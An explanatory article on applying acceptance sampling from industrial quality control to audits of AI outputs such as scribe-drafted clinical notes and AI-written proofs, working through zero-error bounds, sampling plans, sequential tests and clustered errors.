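# Acceptance Sampling and Random Audits of AI Outputs

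## What sampling can and cannot say about outputs nobody can certify

Acceptance sampling is a method from statistical quality control in which an inspector examines a random sample from a batch and uses the results to decide whether to accept the whole batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the method as a middle option between no inspection and complete inspection. Inspectors use it when testing destroys the item, or when complete inspection would cost too much or take too long. Engineers first used it for telephone parts and ammunition. Complete inspection would also cost too much and take too long for much of what AI systems now write, because there is more text than experts can read and, for many kinds of text, no program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

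### Why some outputs have no checker

Many AI outputs can be checked by a program. If a model writes code to sort a list, a second program can test whether the list comes back in order. Clinical notes are harder to check. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note of the visit. Comparing the draft with the recording will catch a misheard drug name, but *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, places the hard part after transcription, when someone has to select what is clinically relevant and decide what the note can safely leave out. No written rule settles those choices, and they are also where scribes make mistakes most often. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts from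 their own visits, and omissions were the most common fault, found in 18% of the notes. A reader can't detect an omission from the note alone and has to know what happened during the visit.

In litigation, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, and a model can sort a few million emails into relevant and irrelevant. A program can confirm that every email received a code. Whether the code is right depends on what the case is about, how far the wording of the request reaches, and what the lawyer knows about the people writing. Two competent lawyers may disagree. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, found the same gap in a humbler task, pulling facts out of vehicle recall notices. A model can fill every field with the right type of value and still have taken the wrong information from the source, so they asked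 people to compare the records with the notices. (The reviewers judged 98.6% of 720 ratings fully correct.)

An informal proof, one written in ordinary mathematical prose, is a halfway case because a computer can verify each step only if the argument is rewritten in a formal programming language such as Lean. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version. The others need review by a mathematician from the right subfield. In February, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of attempts, that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported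 that the company withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after the October release. A sign error in one had invalidated two related papers, and the company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Even with a Lean proof, a person must still judge whether the formal statement is the theorem that the manuscript claims.

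The note, the email code and the proof share a problem, to different degrees. Nobody has a specification complete enough to test them against, so no machine can test them, and a correct verdict takes a qualified person's time.

### A claim about the lot

The alternative to certifying each output is to review a random sample and make a claim about the whole. Suppose a hospital network holds 100,000 notes, all drafted by one version of one AI scribe. That number is realistic, since *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites an organisation whose scribe assisted more than 300,000 encounters in ten weeks. At that rate, 100,000 notes would take a little over three weeks. Physicians review 300 of the network's notes, drawn at random, and find nothing wrong. The network can then state, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of the 100,000 notes are wrong.

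A clean sample does not show whether any particular unread note is right. One per cent of 100,000 is 1,000, so the sample is compatible with roughly a thousand wrong notes in patients' files, and it does not identify them. An individual note also does not necessarily have a 99% chance of being right. If the scribe handles one dialect or one rare drug badly, the notes that involve it may be wrong far more often than the lot as a whole.

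Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, the Bell Telephone Laboratories engineers who worked out the method, wrote in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) that sampling was not meant to "make sure that each piece in the lot conforms". A buyer who adopts sampling gives up that assurance. Dodge and Romig added that sampling may be a poor choice for vitally important characteristics when complete inspection is feasible, though for AI outputs it usually isn't.

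### From telephone parts to records

Dodge and Romig dated their first concept, a limit on the chance of accepting a bad lot, to 1924, and their second, a ceiling on the average share of defects that remains after inspection, to 1927. They first published them in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), which aimed to give the consumer definite protection against defective material at the least inspection expense. The 1941 paper describes tables that the Bell System was already using on its own products, although NIST credits the original application to the US military, which tested bullets this way in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so an army can't test every round, but if it tests none it may discover the duds in battle.

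The war spread the use of acceptance sampling. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the 1950 military standard MIL-STD-105A to work by Army Ordnance, the Navy and the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The American National Standards Institute adopted a later version in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed in 1974. The last military edition was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), or MIL-STD-105E. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1995, according to Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (2024), but civilian successors remain, the newest of which is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Applying these standards to text is less of a stretch than their origin suggests, because the 1989 edition already listed "data or records" and administrative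 procedures among the things an inspector could sample.

Two of Dodge and Romig's 1941 assumptions fit AI outputs poorly, though. They assumed that an inspector never overlooks a defect, but expert readers cannot guarantee that. They also assumed that when a lot fails, somebody inspects every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones. For the hospital network, that would mean 99,700 more reviews, which it could not take on. Rejecting a lot of AI outputs therefore has to mean something else, such as withholding the notes, regenerating them with another model, or returning them to the physicians who saw the patients.

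### What a sample is for

People draw samples for four purposes, and a sample that suits one can be useless for another.

The simplest use of sampling is to estimate an error rate, which doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, did this for coding assistants' responses to their users. Two language models scored about 3,900 of the 6,818 components of these responses, such as factual claims and diagnoses of faults, and a researcher checked 400 of the scores by hand. The sample included extra components from the rarer categories because a uniform sample would have contained too few of them. Explanations of mechanisms and diagnoses of root causes were wrong about 10% of the time, and 23.0% of Claude's responses and 21.6% of Codex's contained at least one inaccurate component.

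Accepting or rejecting a lot requires a rule fixed in advance. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to align a medical language model, a batch of annotations had to contain at least 95% qualified items, and a batch that failed its audit sample went back for rework. Dodge and Romig insisted, and NIST repeats, that the number of defects in a sample does not estimate the lot's quality and only indicates what to do next. ISO's 2026 standard instead describes acceptance as resting implicitly on an estimate of the share of faulty items that the process produces. In practice, deciding on a lot and estimating its quality differ mostly in the sample size they need. Requiring a sample of 75 notes to be free of errors may be enough to reject very bad lots, but at 95% confidence such a sample is compatible with any error rate from zero to nearly 4%, a range too wide to make a good published estimate.

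A single error is sometimes enough to decide whether to keep using a system. A hospital that finds one invented drug allergy may switch off its AI scribe, whatever the average quality of its notes. The relevant figure is then the chance that the sample contains at least one such error. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated this chance for the claims inside one AI-generated document. If a document has 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer checks five at random, by their formula the reviewer misses both false claims 76% of the time. A reader who initially thought the document equally likely to be clean or to contain two false claims should, after the check finds no errors, put the probability that it is clean at only about 57%. In test documents that Bańka and Chudziak built from labelled claims, again with two false claims and five checks, the share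 of faulty documents that passed rose with length, from 22% at 10 claims to 88% at 80.

The fourth purpose is to influence the producer. ISO says its scheme is meant to work through "the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". Dodge and Romig had seen this effect at Bell, where the expense of screening whole lots after a failure pushed factories to control quality during manufacture. The producer of an AI output may be a vendor, the team that writes the prompts, or the model itself, if audit results feed into training.

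Confusing these purposes produces misleading numbers. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised 14, a total of 2.4%. That figure is the share of manuscripts in which somebody found a problem during the first days. It is not an error rate, because nobody drew those 17 manuscripts at random, and the error rate of the other 705 is unknown.

### The terms, applied to 100,000 notes

A *lot* is a defined batch of outputs that a reviewer judges together. The military standard calls for units made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time, and ISO calls for one producer and one process. A lot that mixes versions can hide a bad update. If the old version of the scribe wrote 90,000 of the notes with a 1% error rate, and an update wrote the last 10,000 with an 11% error rate, the rate for the whole lot is 2%. A random sample also supports claims only about the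 lot it came from. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. A random sample of the manuscripts would therefore support a claim about those 722, but not about how the model does on problems in general.

In a factory, an *error* is a departure from the specification. Notes have no full specification, so a qualified reviewer decides what counts as an error. The error rate is the share of notes with at least one error, however many errors each note contains. The Davis physicians recorded 142 errors with a severity of at least 1, spread over 114 notes, which makes about 40 errors per hundred notes but an error rate of 32%.

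Errors also differ in severity. The military standard has three severity classes. The physicians graded the Davis notes from 0 to 5, and the notes contain plausible examples of each class.

| Class | Test in the 1989 standard | Example from Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Unlikely to reduce usability materially | An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer |
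| Major | Likely to cause failure or reduce usability materially | A false statement that the patient was on methadone |
| Critical | Likely to make conditions hazardous for people who depend on the product | An instruction to start aspirin that was never part of the plan |

An inspector should set a separate limit for each class of error, because a lot with 5% critical errors is much worse than one with 5% minor errors.

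*Random selection* means choosing notes by chance alone. Dodge and Romig pictured numbered chips in a mixing bowl; a random number generator run over the list of notes does the same job. In the Davis study, 19 of the 356 notes, or 5.3%, contained an error that posed a potentially serious risk if left uncorrected. Scaling up would give about 5,300 such notes in the lot of 100,000, but the Davis notes were not chosen at random. The physicians were volunteers who rated their own notes from a couple of chosen days, and most rated fewer than the project had asked for. Taylor and colleagues warn that this could have biased the results. The medical group in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* did choose notes at random, though its clinicians also audited their own.

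The 95% confidence level describes the sampling procedure. If more than 1% of the 100,000 notes were wrong, fewer than one in twenty random draws of 300 would contain no errors. This does not mean that this lot has a 95% probability of being good. Calculating that probability would require a starting belief about the scribe, like the even odds in Bańka and Chudziak's model.

The hospital can accept a bad lot or reject a good one. Suppose it agrees with the vendor that one wrong note in a thousand is good quality and one in a hundred is unacceptable, and that it will accept the lot only if all 300 reviewed notes are right. The *consumer's risk* is the chance that a lot with 1% errors passes, about 5%. The *producer's risk* is the chance that a lot with 0.1% errors fails, about 26%. Dodge and Romig found the same imbalance with lots of 1,000 pieces. With the consumer's risk held at 10%, a rule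 that allowed no defects in a sample of 75 pieces rejected 29% of lots from a process running at its normal quality, while a rule that allowed two defects in 170 rejected 4%.

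## The mathematics of how many reviews bound an error rate

The hospital network reviewed 300 notes, found no errors, and claimed that at most about 1% of its 100,000 notes are wrong. If a share p of the notes is wrong, a note drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such notes are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, that probability is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. It is even lower at higher error rates, so the network can rule out rates above 1% at 95% confidence.

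### Zero-error plans and the rule of three

To find the sample size for a chosen bound, the network requires the chance of a clean sample to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a bound of 1%, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is −0.01005. The quotient is 298.1, so the network needs 299 reviews, none of which finds an error.

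When p is small, the formula simplifies to about n = 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. Equivalently, n reviews that find no errors give an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article addressed to surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 10%.

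| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Rule of three | Wrong notes per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 10 |

A bound ten times tighter requires ten times as many reviews, so the method takes a lot of reviewing for severe errors, where even ten in 100,000 may be too many. Raising the confidence level adds fewer reviews. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula, which raises the network's requirement for a 1% bound from 299 reviews to 459, an increase of about half.

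All these numbers hold only if reviewers recognize every wrong note they open. If they notice only a share s of the errors, the chance of recording one on any draw falls from p to s × p, and the sample has to grow by a factor of roughly 1/s. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies this correction to logs of AI agents at work. When 5% of the logs contain a violation, its estimate of the sample needed to be 95% sure of catching at least one is about 75 logs if human graders notice 80% of violations, and about 120 if an automatic scanner notices half. The problem is worse when nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, because one fallible verdict per output generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing language models.

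### A bound is not an estimate

The rule of three gives the highest rate still compatible with the sample, but people often use it as if it were the likely rate. Regulatory guidance tells drug companies to apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials and surfaced only once the drug was on sale, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The article warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. If a drug was tested on 300 people, the rule gives a figure of 1% for any side effect that none of them had, however rare the effect may be, because the figure comes from the size of the trial.

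In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare the rule with Bayesian methods, which start from a stated belief about the rate (a prior) and update it with the data. They warn that cautious bounds can cause problems when used in later calculations. Suppose the hospital network is deciding how many staff to hire to correct notes. If it uses the 1% bound, it will plan for 1,000 corrections. After 300 clean reviews, a Bayesian who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would expect about 330 wrong notes.

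The Bayesian approach has its own difficulty because priors meant to express ignorance disagree with each other. After 300 clean reviews, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an upper bound of 0.99%, nearly the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives 0.64%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should use real prior information, such as results from earlier lots, and be open about it. That is good advice for the network's own planning, but it is less useful in a dispute with a vendor, who will have a different prior.

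### Why a bigger lot hardly needs a bigger sample

The formula does not include lot size. Many people find this hard to accept because they expect a sample of 300 notes to give a tighter bound on the error rate for a lot of 1,000 than for a lot of 100,000.

They do, but the difference is small until the sample takes up a large part of the lot. The formula treats each draw as if the reviewer put the note back before drawing the next. Real reviewers don't read the same note twice, so each right note they remove slightly raises the share of wrong ones among those left. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If a lot of N notes contains D wrong ones, the chance that a sample of n misses them all is

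(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

In a lot of 100,000 notes, 1,000 of them wrong, the first factor is 0.99 and the 298th is still 0.98997, so the product is close to a power of 0.99. The table shows how many clean reviews are needed to rule out a 1% error rate for different lot sizes.

| Notes in the lot | Wrong notes at 1% | Clean reviews needed | Share of the lot reviewed |
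|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95% |
| 500 | 5 | 225 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| Unlimited | – | 299 | – |

A clinic with 1,000 notes needs nearly as many reviews as a network with 100,000 for the same assurance. Large producers can therefore review a much smaller share of their notes, and a small clinic that reviews 10% of its notes gets very little assurance. If it reviews 100 of 1,000 notes and finds no errors, it still can't rule out an error rate of 2.5%.

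The first row of the table also holds for lots of any size. To be 95% sure that a lot contains no wrong notes, a reviewer has to read 95% of it, because a single wrong note is equally likely to be anywhere in the lot. For the network, that means reading 95,000 notes.

The choice of distribution also depends on what the claim is about. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on yes-or-no inspection, uses the hypergeometric distribution for an isolated lot and the binomial distribution, which does not depend on lot size, for a stream of lots from one process. The hypergeometric therefore fits a claim about last week's notes, while the binomial fits a claim about how often the scribe errs, even if the network has read every note from last week. The claim about the scribe also requires assuming that errors occur independently and at a constant rate.

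### When the sample contains errors

Suppose the physicians find three wrong notes among the 300. The best single guess is now 1%, and the upper bound must be higher. Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact method in 1934. The network looks for the error rate at which a sample with three errors or fewer would be just barely too lucky to believe, with a probability of exactly 5%:

P(at most k errors in n reviews, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

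Here k is the number of errors found, and the probability is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 through k errors. When k = 0, the sum is just (1 − p)^n, so the zero-error formula is a special case. For larger k, there is no simple formula for p, so a computer finds it numerically.

| Errors found in 300 reviews | Best guess | Upper bound | Reviews that would have kept the bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
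| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% | 773 |

The first error raises the bound more than any later one, increasing it by more than half. The network would have needed 174 more reviews to keep the bound at its zero-error level.

Most programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance that the true error rate lies beyond each end. When the sample contains no errors, the lower end is zero, and GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval then carries 97.5% confidence. For 300 reviews that find no errors, the program gives an upper limit of 1.22%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 0.99%. Two auditors with identical samples can therefore publish different bounds if one uses the two-sided limit and the other uses the one-sided bound.

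Textbooks often teach a simpler interval, the Wald interval, which puts a margin based on the bell curve on either side of the observed error rate. It fails badly at low error rates. After 300 reviews with no errors, both ends of the interval are zero, which wrongly implies that none of the network's notes contain errors.

### Building a plan that controls both risks

A bound protects only the hospital, and the vendor wants protection too. Consider a looser agreement than the earlier one, suited to minor errors, in which an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is unacceptable. The producer's risk may be at most 5% and the consumer's risk at most 10%, which *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives as the customary values. The task is to find the smallest sample size n and the acceptance number c that satisfy both:

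P(at most c errors in n reviews, if the rate is 1%) ≥ 0.95

P(at most c errors in n reviews, if the rate is 5%) ≤ 0.10

For a given acceptance number c, a larger sample makes a bad lot less likely to be accepted, but it also makes a good lot more likely to exceed c errors and be rejected. The first condition therefore sets a maximum sample size for each c, and the second sets a minimum. The designer starts at c = 0 and raises c until the minimum is no larger than the maximum.

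| Acceptance number | Largest sample the vendor's risk allows | Smallest sample the hospital's risk requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

With c = 0, the hospital needs at least 45 reviews and the vendor can tolerate at most 5, so no sample size satisfies both. With c = 3, any sample size from 132 to 137 does. The hospital will review 132 notes and accept the lot if three or fewer are wrong.

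The operating characteristic curve shows the probability of acceptance under this plan at every error rate, including those not specified in the agreement. The table compares this plan with the zero-error plan of 45 reviews, which gives the hospital the same protection at a 5% error rate.

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance: 132 reviews, up to 3 errors | Chance of acceptance: 45 reviews, no errors |
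|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| 1% | 95.6% | 63.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% | 40.3% |
| 3% | 43.8% | 25.4% |
| 4% | 22.2% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 7% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The zero-error plan requires a third as many reviews but fails more than a third of the lots that meet the agreed standard. The network may accept those failures if it can regenerate the notes overnight, but if forty physicians have to rewrite them, the larger plan's 87 additional reviews are worth doing.

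Neither plan reliably separates good lots from bad when their error rates fall between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. The larger plan accepts 44% of lots with 3% errors. The hospital can narrow this grey zone only by bringing the two rates closer together, which steeply increases the number of reviews. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a 500-item lot with an acceptable rate of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. The plan requires 51 reviews when the unacceptable rate is 15%, but 226, nearly half the lot, when it is 8%.

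The agreed risks also affect the number of reviews, though less. *AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026) describes a program that searches for the smallest plan. With the same limits of 1% and 5%, but risks of 2% for the producer and 15% for the consumer, it returns 144 reviews and an acceptance number of 4.

Truong and colleagues also cover plans for measured quantities, such as the moisture in milk powder. These plans need far fewer items than plans based on yes-or-no verdicts, because a measurement shows how close an item came to failing. In one of their examples, it takes 18 measurements to distinguish a 0.5% defect rate from a 3% one. The smaller sample depends on assuming that the measurements follow a known curve, such as the normal distribution, all the way into the tail where the failures are. Nobody has established such a curve for the quality of clinical notes,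 so having physicians score notes from 0 to 100 would not by itself justify a similarly small sample.

### Stopping early

Suppose the hospital has planned 299 reviews with no errors allowed, to rule out an error rate of 1%, and the physicians find one wrong note. According to the table of exact bounds, 473 reviews with one error would also have been enough, so someone proposes reading 174 more notes. If those have no errors, can the hospital accept the lot?

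Extending a sample after finding an error raises the consumer's risk above the stated 5%. If an inspector finds one error in 299 reviews and accepts the lot after 174 more reviews without an error, a lot with 1% errors can pass in two ways. It has a 5.0% chance of showing no errors in the first 299 reviews and a 2.6% chance of showing exactly one, then none in the next 174. The real consumer's risk is therefore 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more. Extensions are legitimate only if the inspector writes them into the plan beforehand and counts them in the risk.

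In *double sampling*, the inspector draws a first sample, accepts the lot if it has very few errors, rejects it if it has many, and draws a second sample only if the result is in between. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for lots of 1,000, where a 1% error rate is acceptable and 5% is unacceptable. A single plan takes 134 reviews and allows up to three errors. The matching double plan starts with 88 reviews. The inspector accepts the lot if there is at most one error and rejects it if there are four or more. After two or three errors, the inspector reviews another 88 items and accepts the lot if the total is no more than four. Both plans accept about 8% of lots at the unacceptable rate, and the double plan accepts slightly more good lots. On average, the double plan takes about 106 reviews when 1% of the items are wrong, 131 when 3% are, and 113 when 5% are. Its average is below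 134 at every error rate, though a particular lot may need 176 reviews.

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Analysis* (1947) extends the idea to a test that can stop after any review. The test keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the results are under the unacceptable error rate than under the acceptable one. For the hospital's agreement, each wrong note adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 to the score, and each right note adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.0412. The hospital accepts the lot once the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and rejects it once the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. These two thresholds use the agreed risks, 0.05 and 0.10, and their complements, 0.95 and 0.90.

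A lot is accepted if the first 55 notes reviewed are all correct. One wrong note postpones acceptance to the 95th review, and each further wrong note adds another 40 reviews. The lot is rejected if two of the first nine notes are wrong. The average is about 85 reviews for a lot with 1% errors and about 71 for a lot with 5%, compared with 132 for the single plan.

The test takes longest in the grey zone, where the score can stay between the two limits for a long time, and in principle it may never stop. It also needs the verdicts one at a time. If twenty physicians each read a batch of notes over the same weekend, the hospital has paid for all the reviews before anyone can compute the score. *Attribute Sampling Plans* raises the same objection to double sampling when results are slow, as with food tests that take two or three days. Sequential plans are much better suited to a single expert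 working through a list, such as a mathematician checking proofs, than to a large panel.

### Repairing the lots that fail

Statisticians call Dodge and Romig's treatment of failed lots, full inspection with every bad item replaced, *rectifying inspection*. It lets a buyer calculate the average error rate of everything that leaves the inspection station, whatever comes in. Accepted lots keep their errors, apart from those in the sample, and failed lots leave with none. If Pa is the chance of acceptance at error rate p, then

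average outgoing error rate = Pa × p × (N − n)/N

The average outgoing error rate is low when lots arrive nearly perfect. It is also low when they arrive in terrible shape, because almost all of them fail and inspectors clean them. The rate peaks in between, and its peak value is called the *average outgoing quality limit*. For the plan with 132 reviews and lots of 100,000, the peak comes when about 2.2% of incoming notes are wrong, and the outgoing average is then about 1.5%.

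This guarantee is unusually strong because it requires no knowledge of the incoming quality, but it also requires many reviews. With 2% errors, 27% of lots fail, and reviewers check about 27,000 outputs per lot on average. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives a smaller example, a plan that takes 52 items from a lot of 10,000 and allows three defects. The plan reaches its limit of 3.7% when 6% of incoming items are defective, and inspectors then examine an average of 3,836 items per lot.

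The guarantee doesn't apply if a hospital regenerates failed lots with another model, because the formula counts a failed lot as error-free once it has been dealt with, and the new notes will contain errors. The hospital would have to sample the new lot as well.

### What acceptance does not tell the buyer

A consumer's risk of 10% means that a bad lot has a 10% chance of being accepted. This is easy to confuse with the chance that an accepted lot is bad, which can be very different.

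Suppose the hospital applies the plan with 132 reviews to 1,000 weekly lots, each with an error rate of either 1% (good) or 5% (bad). If 100 lots are bad, about 10 of them pass, along with about 860 of the 900 good lots, so 1.1% of the 870 accepted lots are bad. If half of the lots are bad, about 50 bad lots and 478 good ones pass, so 9.4% of the accepted lots are bad. If 900 are bad, about 89 bad lots and 96 good ones pass, so an accepted lot is only slightly more likely to be good than bad.

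The plan and its consumer's risk are the same in all three cases. Only the proportion of lots that are bad differs, and a sample from one lot cannot measure it. A hospital that wants to know how far to trust an acceptance has to look at its earlier lots.

In the extreme case, a scribe makes errors at a constant rate of 5%. The hospital would reject nine lots in ten and accept the tenth because of a lucky sample, though that lot would be practically as bad as the others. Acceptance sampling sorts good lots from bad ones, so it can improve what the hospital keeps only if the lots differ in quality or if inspectors repair the ones that fail.

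### A test on annotated data

The closest published precedent for applying these plans to text is *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024), which proposes acceptance sampling for the labels that people attach to training data. Klie and colleagues believed they were the first to propose this. They had found that projects usually check a small subset, report the error rate as a single number, and give no reason for the sample size. They calculated that when the true error rate is 5%, an estimate from a sample of 100 has a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points.

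"On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation" compares two uses of reviews. A project can estimate the error rate with an exact confidence interval of a chosen width, or only decide whether to accept the batch. The paper's strict setting treats a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, and its relaxed setting uses 2% and 5%. For batches of 1,000, it concludes that acceptance sampling can cut the number of reviews by up to 50% "while providing the same statistical guarantees".

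Some of Klie and colleagues' figures need correcting. The caption for the relaxed setting gives a single plan of 425 reviews with up to eight errors allowed, which would reject about half of all batches with an acceptable 2% errors. The number should be 245, so two digits were probably swapped. The strict plan, 428 reviews with up to eight errors, fits a consumer's risk of 5%, and the relaxed plan of 245 fits a risk of 10%. However, the paper's table of settings lists risks of 10% and 20%, for which the smallest plans would be 360 reviews with up to seven errors and 175 reviews with up to six. The paper also wrongly describes the consumer's risk as the chance that an accepted batch meets the acceptable level. By that definition, a consumer's risk of 10% would mean that nine in ten accepted batches were substandard.

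The main idea still holds, and the corrected plans need fewer reviews than the printed ones. The claim of equal guarantees is less well supported. In the strict setting, the interval had to hold with 99% confidence, while the plan could accept a bad batch one time in twenty. The plan therefore needs fewer reviews partly because it requires less certainty and partly because it doesn't estimate the error rate.

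Klie and colleagues then ran the methods 1,000 times on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003 marks the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences, or 6.42%, contain a wrong label. IMDB labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 499 of 24,799 labels, or 2.01%, are wrong. The table gives the average number of reviews. "Capped" means that the sequential test never uses more reviews than the single plan.

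| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Sequential test, uncapped | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential test, capped | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Interval, if the project expects the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Interval, if the project expects the unacceptable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

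On CoNLL, almost every run ended in rejection, which is correct under both settings, and the sequential test needed fewer than 100 reviews because errors appeared quickly. On IMDB under the strict setting, the true error rate falls between 1% and 3%, and the runs were split between accepting and rejecting the dataset. Under the relaxed setting, the rate is slightly above the acceptable 2%, and most runs accepted the dataset.

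The reduction in reviews varies by dataset and setting. On CoNLL, a single plan needed 27% fewer reviews than the more efficient interval in the strict setting and 3% fewer in the relaxed one. On IMDB in the relaxed setting, it needed more reviews than the interval, 305 against 260. Most of the reduction comes from stopping early. One published figure is an exception, since the uncapped test averaged 620 reviews on IMDB in the relaxed setting, where the single plan took 305. That average is hard to explain because IMDB's error rate is almost exactly the acceptable 2%, and at that rate Wald's formula, with the listed risks of 5% and 20%, predicts only about 110 reviews.

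The strict single plan requires 428 reviews for a batch of 1,000, 585 for CoNLL and 682 for IMDB. These increases are too large to fit Klie and colleagues' statement that larger batches change the sample size only slightly. The plan reviews 43% of a batch of 1,000, and at that share the batch size still affects how many reviews are needed. A team that uses 428 reviews for a dataset of 25,000 labels will do about 250 too few.

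## Sampling a continuous stream from a changing model

Klie and colleagues tested datasets that were complete before sampling began, whereas an AI scribe keeps producing notes and its model changes over time. The Department of Defense based its 1989 sampling plans on lots from "a stable environment". In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this ideal more exactly as statistical control, in which each item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others.

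AI output violates both conditions. Notes that share a template or a badly worded instruction tend to contain errors together. The error rate can change whenever the vendor updates the model, someone edits the prompt, or a new clinic sends different patients, and the hospital may not hear about any of these events.

A continuous stream also has no natural lots. The hospital can define lots by calendar period, but longer lots are more likely to mix outputs from two versions of the model, and shorter lots require more reviews overall. Because the required sample size hardly depends on lot size, seven daily lots need nearly seven times as many reviews as one weekly lot for the same assurance about each lot.

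### Errors that come in clusters

In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and gets the other 20% wrong because it confuses minutes with hours. Once a reviewer has seen one of these errors, seeing another adds little information. The same is true of answers to a single prompt, because they share its content and often contain the same mistakes. Dey and colleagues therefore treat prompts, rather than answers, as the units of their audit.

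The design effect measures how much information the overlap costs. If reviewers read m outputs from each template, and r is the correlation between the errors of two outputs from the same template, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The formula comes from the variance of the error count. For m independent outputs with error rate p, the variance is m × p(1 − p). If the outputs are correlated, each one also has a covariance of r × p(1 − p) with each of the other m − 1, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of reviews by this design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would estimate the error rate equally precisely.

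Suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 notes, 20 from each of 50 templates, and r is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the reviews provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. If reviewers find no errors, the upper bound is about 1.4%, whereas applying the rule of three to 1,000 reviews would have given 0.3%. The table shows other ways to allocate the same 1,000 reviews.

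| Templates | Notes from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent reviews | Upper bound if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 | 0.54% |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 | 6.0% |

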